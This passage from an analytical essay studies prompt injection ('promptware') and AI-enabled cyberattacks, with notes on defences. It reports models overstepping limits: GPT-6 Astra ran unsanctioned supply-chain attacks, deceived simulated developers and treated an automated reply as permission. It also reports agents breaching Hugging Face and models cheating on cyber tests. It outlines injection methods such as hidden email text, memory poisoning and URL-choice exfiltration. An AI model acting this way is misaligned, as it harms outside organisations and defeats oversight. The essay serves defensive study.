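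Some of the coverage was less cautious. Tom's Hardware's *The first AI-powered ransomware has been discovered* had a subheading about hackers finally finding a practical use for local AI models. The NYU researchers then contacted ESET, which updated its account on 3 September to say that the researchers' prototype closely resembled its samples. Tom's Hardware and Infosecurity Magazine also corrected their accounts. ESET still describes the samples as the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. That is a defensible description of the software, but PromptLock is not evidence that criminals were using such software in 2025.

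Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) lists PromptLock as experimental, but says that the Russian state-backed group APT28 used other malware, called PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine. PROMPTSTEAL had an online model write commands to collect system information and copy documents. The attackers' prompts named the folders and file types, so the model didn't decide which files were valuable.

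### Conventional code around the model

In the shop attack, the attacker sent one message and the shop's own software carried out the remaining steps. In the Nx and NYU cases, the attacker's program was already running on the user's computer. It called the model, stored the answers and acted on them. That program could already read the user's files, so the model gave the attacker no new access and only helped decide which files to take.

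The Nx script used the victim's own assistant, with the victim's account and permissions, so for one step it resembled promptware. In Ransomware 3.0, the NYU prototype, the model belonged to the attacker, so it was a hacking tool rather than a hijacked application. Having no AI assistant installed protected a developer from the AI step in Nx but would not have protected them from Ransomware 3.0.

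Both cases still show that a model can adapt a search to a computer the attacker has never seen. When McCarty tested the first Nx prompt, Gemini's search command failed because macOS didn't support two of its options, so Gemini rewrote the command and tried again. The NYU prototype similarly corrected its own code.

Recognising valuable files was the weaker part of the NYU models' performance. They did fairly well when a file's name revealed its contents, but poorly when its value depended on what the file did. An attacker who sends one general message to many unfamiliar applications would often need the model to judge a target by what it does, because the most damaging target may be an ordinary-looking setting or a price column.

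These results come from models available in August 2025, and attackers have had better ones since. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a case from Google in which attackers using an AI coding chatbot went from breaking into a cloud system to stealing credentials en masse in under six hours.

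## How well current models find and exploit targets unaided

In the Nx and NYU cases, the models only had to pick out files the attacker's program could already read. An adaptive chain against an unfamiliar application may also require the model to find and exploit a weakness. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested this ability since 2023, and its results for 2026 show very fast improvement. But AISI's models were following their testers' instructions and did not have to accept any from a stranger, as a hijacked application's model does.

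### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

AISI runs its longer tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built to be attacked. The best known, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines in four subnetworks, according to The Decoder. The model has to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. The attack involves exploring the network, exploiting flaws, stealing credentials, moving between machines and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). The model runs as a ReAct agent with the tools of Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking software. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

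Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete all 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all 10. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit.

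In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of the same model finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10, although Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives an earlier AISI figure of 2.

Ten attempts are too few to measure these rates precisely. A model that finishes 3 times in 10 could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from 3 to 6 could be luck. Better evidence of progress is that the newer checkpoint was also the first model to finish AISI's second range, an industrial control system called "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

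The Last Ones was also an easy target because the model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access. In July, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so some successes may not reflect the skills the tests were meant to measure.

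### A harder network with no planted route

AISI later built Zero Energy, a range with stronger security than The Last Ones and, unlike it, no route through the network deliberately left for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it, though it had the best result on The Last Ones in an earlier AISI comparison.

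The models had to recover the stored, scrambled form of an administrator's password from the research part of the network without being given a method. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the models formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

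A configuration mistake let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, which made the test easier than AISI intended. The network had automated security software but no staff or AI system responding to intrusions. AISI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, he added that the result doesn't show a model could evade a capable security team. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

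Results on real software are more mixed. The security company Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra challenges that involved finding a new flaw or exploiting a known one in a realistic system. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol but left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top category. GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws, some in widely used software. OpenAI reports that the model also built an attack in which opening a web file in a browser was enough to run commands on the computer.

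### Attacks that nobody requested

The range tests measure what models can do when told to attack a named target. In September 2026, AISI published a test of whether models would attack other targets without being asked. AISI looked for supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install, as the Nx attacker did.

In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the model's task was to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. Other LLMs simulated the whole environment, so nothing the model did affected a real system. AISI also switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block this kind of activity.

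According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. GPT-6 Astra's methods included inventing identities to deceive developers, using fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews and delivering malicious code to open-source projects. It still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

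LLMs simulated the developers and their websites, so these percentages measure how often a model chose to attack and persisted to the end. They are much weaker evidence of whether the attack would have worked on real people. AISI also cautions that the models may have behaved differently because they noticed signs of a simulation.

By then, autonomous AI agents had already breached a real target, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the breach in July 2026. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI later confirmed the agents had broken out of one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations. AISI counts this among several cases in which AI systems told only to complete an evaluation attacked outside targets.

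While comparing two ranges, AISI ran seven models 122 times in total, and some agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. OpenAI explains that AISI had allowed internet access for downloading tools, but hadn't explicitly told the agents how they could and couldn't use it. GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the simulated network. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had gained access to three organisations' systems during misconfigured tests.

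In these cases, unlike on the ranges, the agents attacked targets that nobody had given them, and at Hugging Face they succeeded against a real organisation. However, in AISI's test GPT-5.6 Sol was trying to finish the task it already had, not deciding what would be worth stealing. None of these incidents involved an attacker's instructions, so they are examples of models overstepping, not of promptware.

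### Ability and acceptance

An injected attack has to clear two hurdles. The model must accept the attacker's instructions, and it must then be able to carry them out. If *a* is the probability that it accepts and *c* is the probability that it completes the attack once it has accepted, the attack succeeds with probability

*a* × *c*

The range tests measure only *c*. They effectively set *a* to 1, because the model's legitimate operator assigns the attack. A model that is better at hacking is therefore not necessarily more dangerous inside an application. In a hypothetical case, a model that completes every attack it accepts, but accepts only 2% of injected instructions, would succeed 2% of the time. A weaker model that accepts 50% of them and completes 10% of those would succeed 5% of the time.

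The two probabilities may also move in opposite directions. GPT-6 Astra is a much better attacker than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI says it is also significantly more robust to prompt injection. The range results don't show whether replacing Sol with Astra would make an application safer.

*c* also can't simply be copied from a range test, because a model that accepts an instruction at the start may refuse a later one, and an attack that takes 15 hours gives it many chances to refuse. The larger model in the NYU ransomware test often refused to read the sensitive files it had been asked to find, and one of the agents that Rehberger hijacked eventually stopped following his instructions.

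In the supply-chain test, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. This behaviour is worrying and bears on acceptance, but the reply came from the test's own set-up, in answer to the model's question, and the model might give less weight to a stranger's text on a web page.

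In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested more directly whether a model would accept injected instructions. Its researchers hijacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user, by combining such instructions with two conventional software flaws. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they were logged in. OpenAI presents the work as an example of outside testers helping it find and fix such flaws. CAISI's experts devised the attack themselves, so the test measured whether an expert's plan would work, not whether the hijacked model could make one.

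### The same model in a chat window

If a shop replaced its chatbot's 2024 model with GPT-6.2 Astra and changed nothing else, the new model could not use most of the ability that AISI measured. In a range, the model can write a program, run it, read the error and try again for hours. The test shop's model had three tools and returned its database command without seeing what the command did. The exchange probably took a few thousand tokens, less than a ten-thousandth of a median Zero Energy run.

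Some of AISI's other results suggest that strong models can succeed with fewer tokens. AISI limits its self-contained cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens, and Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt within that limit. AISI estimates that each of the six would take an expert at least eight hours. But 2.5 million tokens is far more than a shop would use to serve one customer.

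On the other hand, the shop attack (the APwT) required so little hacking that a much weaker model managed it. The disabled safeguards probably matter less here too, because a command that changes prices looks like ordinary shop administration, while a classifier designed to catch hacking might stop an attack on a company network.

The range results are more relevant to applications whose models can run commands, such as coding assistants and agents like OpenClaw. AISI's ranges start with initial network access, which is roughly what an attacker would have after hijacking an assistant on an employee's computer. If the assistant followed the attacker's instructions, it could use the employee's permissions and might have hours to work before anyone noticed. But a real company might have the monitoring that the ranges lacked.

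Many applications use cheaper models than the top scorers in these tests, but those models may be only months behind. AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. They were further behind on The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 roughly matched Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

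### Which steps the evidence covers

There is some direct evidence that an agent can work out where it is running. AISI put OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated environment, to see what it could learn, and its reconnaissance was far better than that of the shop's model. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, OpenClaw identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

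The table compares the steps of the shop attack with the closest evidence from 2026.

| Step | Closest evidence | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the attacker's instructions | GPT-6 Astra sometimes took an automated reply as permission | Whether it would accept a stranger's general request to find and do harm |
| Understand the context | OpenClaw identified AISI from inside a sandbox | Doing so in one reply, with no tools for exploring |
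| Identify the assets | Little, since AISI told the models what to steal in its ranges | Judging what is valuable to an attacker or a victim |
| List possible harms and choose one | GPT-6 Astra chose supply-chain attacks that nobody had requested | Choosing a harm as the goal, instead of as a way to finish another task |
| Carry it out | Both Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed run | Doing so with an application's few tools and its safeguards on |

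The evidence is strongest for models' ability to carry out an attack, and weak for their willingness to follow a stranger's instructions and their ability to identify assets. The lack of evidence on identifying assets is probably less serious than it looks, because a model that can find its own route through Zero Energy should have little trouble noticing that a customer would gain from lower prices. If an injected attack of this kind fails against a current model, it is more likely because the model refused the stranger's request or because the application gave it no way to do harm.

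## What thirty-six recorded attacks show

In the shop attack (the APwT), the application's own model had to work out where it was and what it could damage. The cases described so far are too few to show how unusual that is. Brodt and colleagues cover many more in the January 2026 paper (revised in February) that introduced their promptware kill chain. They sort 36 studies and incidents, from February 2023 to January 2026, by the stages each attack went through.

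### The seven stages

The January version of the paper listed five stages. It treated command and control as the most advanced form of persistence and left out reconnaissance. The revision made both separate stages.

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the model's context window (prompt injection) |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model to do something it would otherwise refuse (jailbreaking) |
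| Reconnaissance | The model reveals what the application is, what it can reach and what harm it could do |
| Persistence | The instructions survive beyond a single inference, in stored content or in the application's memory |
| Command and control | The application keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, applications, users or devices |
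| Actions on objective | The attacker gets a result, such as stolen data, a payment or control of a machine |

An attack doesn't need all seven, since several stages are optional and attackers can skip or merge them.

Reconnaissance came first in the 2011 kill chain because the attacker had to choose a target and prepare a file that would work on it. In promptware, the useful information, such as which files and tools the model can reach, is in the model's context window. An outsider can't see it, so the attacker's text has to enter the context window before reconnaissance can begin. Brodt and colleagues point out in their essay on the kill chain that reconnaissance then works only as well as the victim's model can reason about its context.

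*ChainWatch* (2026) puts reconnaissance back before the injection. It proposes a way to detect attacks on agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. In its six-stage chain, the attacker first lists the available tools and tries some of them, then behaves harmlessly for a while so that later activity stands out less.

Reconnaissance refers to different work in the two orders. An attacker who can use an application, or buy a copy, can study it before attacking. Nassi and colleagues must have learned a good deal about Gemini before they wrote their calendar invitations, and that was reconnaissance in the 2011 sense. The table of 36 attacks leaves it out because the reconnaissance column covers only what the model finds out during the attack.

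### Counting the attacks

These figures come from adding up the marks in Brodt and colleagues' table of incidents.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 to January 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 3 | 12 | 21 | 36 |
| Initial access | 3 | 12 | 21 | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | 2 | 11 | 20 | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Persistence | 0 | 5 | 12 | 17 |
| Command and control | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
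| Lateral movement | 0 | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Actions on objective | 3 | 12 | 21 | 36 |
| Four or more stages | 0 | 7 | 15 | 22 |
| Average number of stages | 2.67 | 3.75 | 3.95 | 3.78 |

The one attack with reconnaissance is the APwT, and the two with command and control through prompts are ZombAI and Reprompt.

A defence that blocked only reconnaissance would therefore have affected one attack in 36. Even there it might not have changed the result, because the shop's model got much of its reconnaissance wrong and still cut the prices. Blocking persistence would have affected 17 attacks and blocking lateral movement 11, although some of those could still have done harm in the conversation where they started. The paper identifies no published defence aimed at reconnaissance, and its absence made very little difference in the recorded attacks.

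The record may understate how useful reconnaissance would be to an attacker. Most of the 36 attacks target a named product, because a researcher who wants a company to fix a flaw has to show the attack working on that company's product. The researcher can study the product for weeks and write the steps in advance. Someone attacking thousands of unknown applications with one message couldn't do that, but hardly anyone publishes research on such attacks.

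The coding also involves judgement. In Reprompt, the attacker's server had Copilot report everything it had learned about the user. The authors count this as theft, but another coder might also count it as reconnaissance. AgentForger, which came too late for the table, would probably be coded as both reconnaissance and command and control, because its operators asked the hijacked agent for a map of the organisation. Including both cases would raise the count to three in 37, still a small minority.

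The paper gives three different totals for attacks with four or more stages. The abstract says "at least" 21 and the introduction "at least" 15, while the summary table lists 13 attacks with four stages and nine with five, for a total of 22. Counting the marks attack by attack also gives 22. The figure of 15 matches the period from 2025 onwards, so the introduction may have left out 2024. The text is also inconsistent about whether five or six of the 2024 attacks were persistent (the table shows five), and it reports two five-stage attacks that year, while the table lists three. These discrepancies don't change the overall picture, but they are a reason to use the table rather than the text.

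### Are attacks getting longer?

Brodt and colleagues conclude that attacks used to have two or three stages and now routinely have four or more. Most of that change came between 2023 and 2024, and there are only three cases from 2023. The average rose from 3.75 stages in 2024 to 3.95 in later attacks. The share with four or more stages rose from 58% to 71%, but 2024 would have had the higher share if two of its three-stage attacks had been counted as having four. No later attack in the table has more than the five stages that the Morris II worm reached in March 2024.

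With differences this small, the coding matters a lot, and some of it is debatable. Rehberger demonstrated attacks on Claude Computer Use in October 2024 and December 2025. Both began with a web page and ended with the attacker's code running on the machine, but only the later one is marked for lateral movement, so it counts as one stage longer. There may be a good reason, but it isn't obvious from the table entries.

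Nine of the 17 persistence marks are for instructions that stay in an email, a support ticket or a similar item until the application retrieves it. Sending one email can therefore count as two stages, initial access and persistence. Without those nine marks, the average would be 3.5 stages for 2024 and 3.67 for the later period.

I'd expect published attacks to become more elaborate even if ordinary ones didn't.

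The authors chose prominent cases, almost all of them demonstrations by researchers, who get little attention for repeating a simple injection. Rehberger alone is responsible for 12 of the 36, so the record partly reflects his interests. Nassi, a co-author of the kill chain paper, also co-wrote three of the studies in it (Morris II, the APwT and the calendar invitations), and all three have five stages. He knows those attacks better than most people, so the coding may well be right. But those three make up a third of the five-stage attacks, and the authors did all the coding themselves.

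The clearest case of someone losing money involved Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet. In November 2024, on the 482nd attempt, a user posed as an administrator and got it to transfer $47,000 in a three-stage attack. Freysa was a public game in which players competed to do this, so it isn't much evidence about crime.

Brodt and colleagues observe that the targets also changed over these years, from chatbots to assistants that control devices and run code. An attack can't persist in an application that stores nothing, or spread from one with no connections. The change in targets therefore supports the claim that more applications now make long attacks possible, which is narrower than the claim Brodt and colleagues make.

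### Malware or a way of writing prompts

Brodt and colleagues want defenders to treat promptware as a class of malware, and they name its types, such as spyware and infostealers, by what the attack achieves. They object to calling the whole attack "prompt injection" because the term describes only how the attack gets in. They reasonably argue that if nobody can reliably keep hostile text out of the context window, defenders need to think about later points where they can still disrupt the attack.

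The framing suits some of the 36 attacks much better than others. Fourteen have only an entry step, usually a jailbreak, and a result, and the older terms already describe those well enough. The comparison with the 2011 kill chain is also loose, since five of the seven stages are missing from at least three attacks that still worked.

*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) accepts the kill chain as a description of an operation but not of the prompt, because one part of a prompt can serve several stages and one stage can draw on several parts. The paper therefore advises against forcing an attack into a sequence. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) uses nine dimensions instead of stages, including whether the agent's user trusted the source. In one of its six public cases, the user had accepted an add-on whose hostile instructions were hidden from ordinary inspection.

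Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK: PIAtlas*, leave the stages out altogether. They classify an attack only by how its wording gets a model to comply, and set aside what the attacker wants and how the text arrives. Their six classes cover text that:

- overrides or replaces the model's instructions
- imitates a more trusted source
- disguises its meaning from filters or reviewers
- gives the model a reason to comply
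- sets up a role or a fictional situation
- dictates the form of the answer

They compared this scheme with 44 others, including the promptware kill chain, and found no category that needed a seventh class.

Each approach leaves out something important. The titles in the calendar attacks imitated the end of Gemini's calendar data. The kill chain has no category for this technique, according to Damianakis and Psounis' comparison. In a competition where people attacked a defended email assistant, 76% of the sampled attack templates used it, compared with 35% in standard test sets.

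PIAtlas, however, would give two identically worded messages the same label even if one disappeared when the conversation ended and the other stayed in the assistant's memory for months. It would also fail to capture what was new about the shop attack, the request for the model to choose its own target, because that request belongs to the attacker's goal, which the scheme does not cover. The shop message would probably fall into the classes for overriding instructions, role-play and dictated answers, along with many ordinary jailbreaks.

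A long attack chain can use simple wording. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft has since fixed, has four stages in the kill chain but uses only two of the six classes. None of the 13 disclosed incidents that Damianakis and Psounis examined needed more than three classes. Many of them worked because of how the text was delivered, such as in a hidden comment.

Describing these attacks by their stages is more useful than calling them malware for someone deciding what an assistant may store or send. A malicious program does much the same thing on every machine that can run it, while a prompt may work in one application, fail in another and stop working after the next model update.

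### What criminals have used

Injected instructions are common on the web, but most have little to do with crime. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive, along with results from two services that scan internet servers. They confirmed 15,387 injections, 78% of them in the site operators' own content. The most common template tells the model to drop its instructions and return random numbers. Thousands of other injections are defensive, meant to stop companies from reusing personal data or to catch bots filling in forms.

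Only 13 of the injections were aimed at stealing data, and nine of those targeted only the system prompt. Another 157 contained commands, for example to delete files or database tables. Nearly all (99%) replaced the model's task with another one. Khodayari and colleagues also tested injections on 13 models in 5,200 runs. The highest success rate was 8%, on smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%.

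These results probably miss the best attacks. The researchers found their candidates by searching a web archive for 3,963 known phrases, and a competent attacker would avoid familiar wording. An attack sent by email or calendar invitation wouldn't be in the archive.

Google ran a similar search and reported in April 2026 that the malicious examples were unsophisticated. Attackers didn't seem to be making large-scale use of the data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025. But malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects both their number and their sophistication to grow. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint found the same templates on several sites, which Forcepoint reads as a sign of organised tools. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated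 campaign.

Reports from later in the year describe attacks with a clearer purpose. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that, by August, criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection.

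Attackers also put instructions in the add-ons that agents use. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* describes how Ox Security analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Ox Security found prompt injection or tool poisoning (hostile instructions in a tool's description) in 22% of the MCP servers and 26% of the agent skills it had flagged. These percentages cover only the flagged components and don't show how many users were harmed.

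The most detailed case comes from Forever Security, which found a planted instruction file on a customer's computer. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) explains that a website can save such a file without the user's approval. The file was written for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When the researchers opened Codex in that folder and gave it any task, Codex changed its own settings and then installed a malicious package. The new settings made every later session run the attacker's command. The attack worked in more than 90% of the researchers' attempts, most of which used a harmless substitute for the package. Forever's software stopped the attack on the customer's computer, and npm has since removed the package.

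By the kill chain's definitions, this attack has initial access, persistence and an action on objective. It probably has escalation as well, since Codex refuses a short request to install the package but accepts it inside a long file of dull engineering guidelines. The researchers fixed all four stages in advance for one product. For a similar attack on Anthropic's Claude Code, they had to devise a quite different method, which worked about half the time.

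Criminals have also let a model choose its own steps by sending it instructions directly, rather than by planting text in someone's application. Symantec ran a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and attackers sent it the full instructions for an attack agent. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026) reports that the agent was to scan for targets, break in, steal databases and passwords, and install cryptocurrency miners. It could take up to 100,000 steps without human approval, and the request defined about 74 tools. The decoy never ran the instructions, so nobody knows how well they would have worked.

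Those attackers used a stranger's model for its free computing power to attack targets elsewhere, and they supplied the instructions and tools themselves. None of these reports describes criminals sending a general message to an unfamiliar application and leaving its model to find something to damage. Criminals have little reason to do so while a popular product like Codex offers many victims whose tools they already know.

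## Defences that look for the expected attack

Most recorded attacks followed a script written for a known product, so a defender who has studied one can look for others like it. Many defences work this way, searching for the wording of an injection or for actions that attackers have used before. This is harder when the application's own model chooses the harmful action, as in the attack on the shop's chatbot (the APwT), because nobody could have listed that action in advance.

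### What each defence observes

| Defence | What it observes | What it assumes | The shop attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | Text on its way to the model | New attacks resemble its training examples | It would probably catch the well-known jailbreak |
| Resistance training | Everything in the context window | Lessons from the training examples carry over to new attacks | Training to ignore retrieved text wouldn't help, because the customer typed the message |
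| Rule against a known action | One kind of action, such as opening an altered web address | The attacker has no other way to get the same result | A rule about web addresses would have nothing to block |
| Behaviour monitor | The application's actions, compared with normal use or known attacks | An attack looks different from ordinary work | The planned tool calls were of the same kind as for the watch |

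A classifier is usually a small separate model that labels text as safe or hostile. Resistance training exposes the application's own model to injected instructions and rewards it for ignoring them. Rules are ordinary code or restrictions built into the product. Some monitors learn what normal use looks like and report departures from it. Others, such as ChainWatch, look for the stages of a known kind of attack.

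These defences are popular partly because users hardly notice them. Brodt and colleagues rate classifiers, training and monitoring as having little effect on what an application can do, and conclude that every measure strong enough to count as prevention makes the application noticeably less useful. Detection requires more work later, because somebody has to update the classifier or retrain the model as new attacks appear.

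A monitor's value also depends on how much detail it records. A log of only the names of the shop's tools would have shown nothing odd, but a log of the SQL would have shown a command that changed prices. An ordinary customer's request only reads them.

### ShadowLeak and the rule about web addresses

Two attacks on ChatGPT show what can happen when a company blocks the method an attacker used last time. Deep Research is a ChatGPT agent that gathers sources and writes a report, and users can connect it to their Gmail account. *ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, describes how a single email could make the agent send inbox data to an attacker. Radware's researchers hid the instructions in the email's formatting, for instance as white text on a white background. The user didn't have to click anything or even open the email.

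Earlier thefts of this kind, such as EchoLeak, relied on the user's device to load something from the attacker's site. In ShadowLeak, the data left from OpenAI's servers, so a company's security software could not detect it (Infosecurity Magazine, *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft*). Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI patched it in early August (ThaiCERT, 2025, *"ShadowLeak" Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research*). OpenAI confirmed the fix on 3 September.

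Such attacks gave ChatGPT an address on the attacker's site and had it add the stolen data to the end. OpenAI therefore restricted ChatGPT to opening web addresses exactly as it had received them, even if the instructions asked for a change.

On 26 September, eight days after publishing ShadowLeak, Radware reported a second attack, *ZombieAgent*, that worked without breaking this rule. The attacker supplied complete web addresses in advance, and ChatGPT conveyed the data by choosing which ones to open. OpenAI needed to stop private data from reaching a stranger by any route, but the rule banned only one.

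OpenAI had also tried to keep attackers out of ChatGPT's memory. Once ChatGPT had used a connected service such as Gmail, it couldn't use its memory in the same chat, and it couldn't open an attacker's address that was stored there. These rules fit an attack in which a hostile email leads to a poisoned memory. ZombieAgent reversed that order by using a shared file to plant a memory, which then made ChatGPT read the attacker's email before every reply, including in new chats.

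Radware also had ChatGPT collect email addresses from the inbox so that the attacker's server could send them the same hostile message. Brodt and colleagues record this as self-replication, although the server does the copying. In the Morris II worm, the assistant copied the text itself. In another test, Radware altered a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice. No rule about web addresses could prevent that attack, because it doesn't need to send any data out.

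Radware says an improved version of the attack worked 100% of the time, but doesn't give the number of attempts. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December 2025, 81 days after the first report, and Radware published its account in January 2026. The fix stops the agent from opening links from emails, with some exceptions, according to *Radware's 'ZombieAgent' Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions* on the news aggregator Particle.news.

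*ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, a press article, compares fixes like these to a new highway guardrail designed to stop small cars but not larger vehicles. The comparison fits the rule against altering addresses. The December rule is broader because it depends on where a link came from, regardless of what ChatGPT does with it, and it would have blocked the email versions of both attacks. But the description of the fix doesn't mention shared files, which Radware also used to deliver its instructions.

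### Required steps and alternative actions

Some simple arithmetic shows why a second route matters so much. Suppose an attack has four steps, all of them necessary, and each succeeds 80% of the time. The whole attack then succeeds with probability

0.8⁴ = 0.41

A defender who reliably blocks any one of the steps reduces this to zero, which is the encouraging argument behind the 2011 kill chain.

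Now suppose the model has reached the last step and can try three different harmful actions, each of which the defences block with probability 0.7. With only one action available, the attacker would succeed 30% of the time. With three, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.7³ = 0.66

To bring this back down to 30%, the defender would have to block each action with 89% probability. If the attack must also pass three earlier steps, with an 80% chance of passing each, its overall chance of success rises from 15% with one possible final action to 34% with a choice of three.

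This calculation assumes that the blocks are independent, so that stopping one action doesn't change the chance of stopping the next. Separate rules, each written for one known action, may come close to that. But a single control that covers all three actions might stop either all of them or none. If it stops them all 70% of the time, the attacker's chance stays at 30% however many actions the model tries, and if it always stops them, the chance is zero.

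In the shop attack, a rule against price changes would still have let the model delete user accounts. But the shop's model had only one try. Such alternatives are more useful to an attacker when the application shows the model the result of each action and lets it continue.

Radware's researchers, not ChatGPT, found the alternative used in ZombieAgent. If a model could find one itself during an attack, the defender would not have weeks to write a new rule.

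### Published defences under adaptive attack

Researchers usually test a defence on a fixed collection of known attacks. An adaptive attack, in this line of research, is one where the attacker revises the wording until it gets past a particular defence. (This is a different matter from an adaptive chain, whose later steps are chosen after the attack has started.)

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences in this way. The original papers for most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. In the main automated method against prompt injection defences, a model writes hostile texts, the researchers score how well each one works, and the model uses the scores to write better ones.

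| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to concentrate on it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classify text as safe or hostile | Above 90% |
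| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or hostile | 71% |
| MELON | Compares the tool calls from two runs | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The standard attacks had success rates as low as 1% against the first two defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Many of the successful texts presented the harmful action as something the assistant had to do before it could finish the user's task. They contained no obvious attempt to override instructions, so a classifier strict enough to catch them would also flag a lot of harmless text.

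MELON is the closest of these to a behaviour monitor. It runs the application once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless dummy task. If both runs produce the same tool call, the call probably came from the retrieved text. The researchers who attacked Gemini through calendar invitations recommended a similar comparison and assumed that defences like it would require months of work from an attacker. The automated search found texts that got past MELON by taking effect only in the real run, even when the search had no information about how the defence worked.

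Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants. Together, the participants broke every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search broke 69% of them.

These attackers had advantages that a real attacker may lack. They had plenty of computing power, and against the classifiers they could see the detector's confidence score after each try. Someone who sends a calendar invitation to a stranger gets no such feedback. A real attacker could practise on their own account if the target is a product like Gemini, but practising on a private application like the test shop would send its owner the failed attempts.

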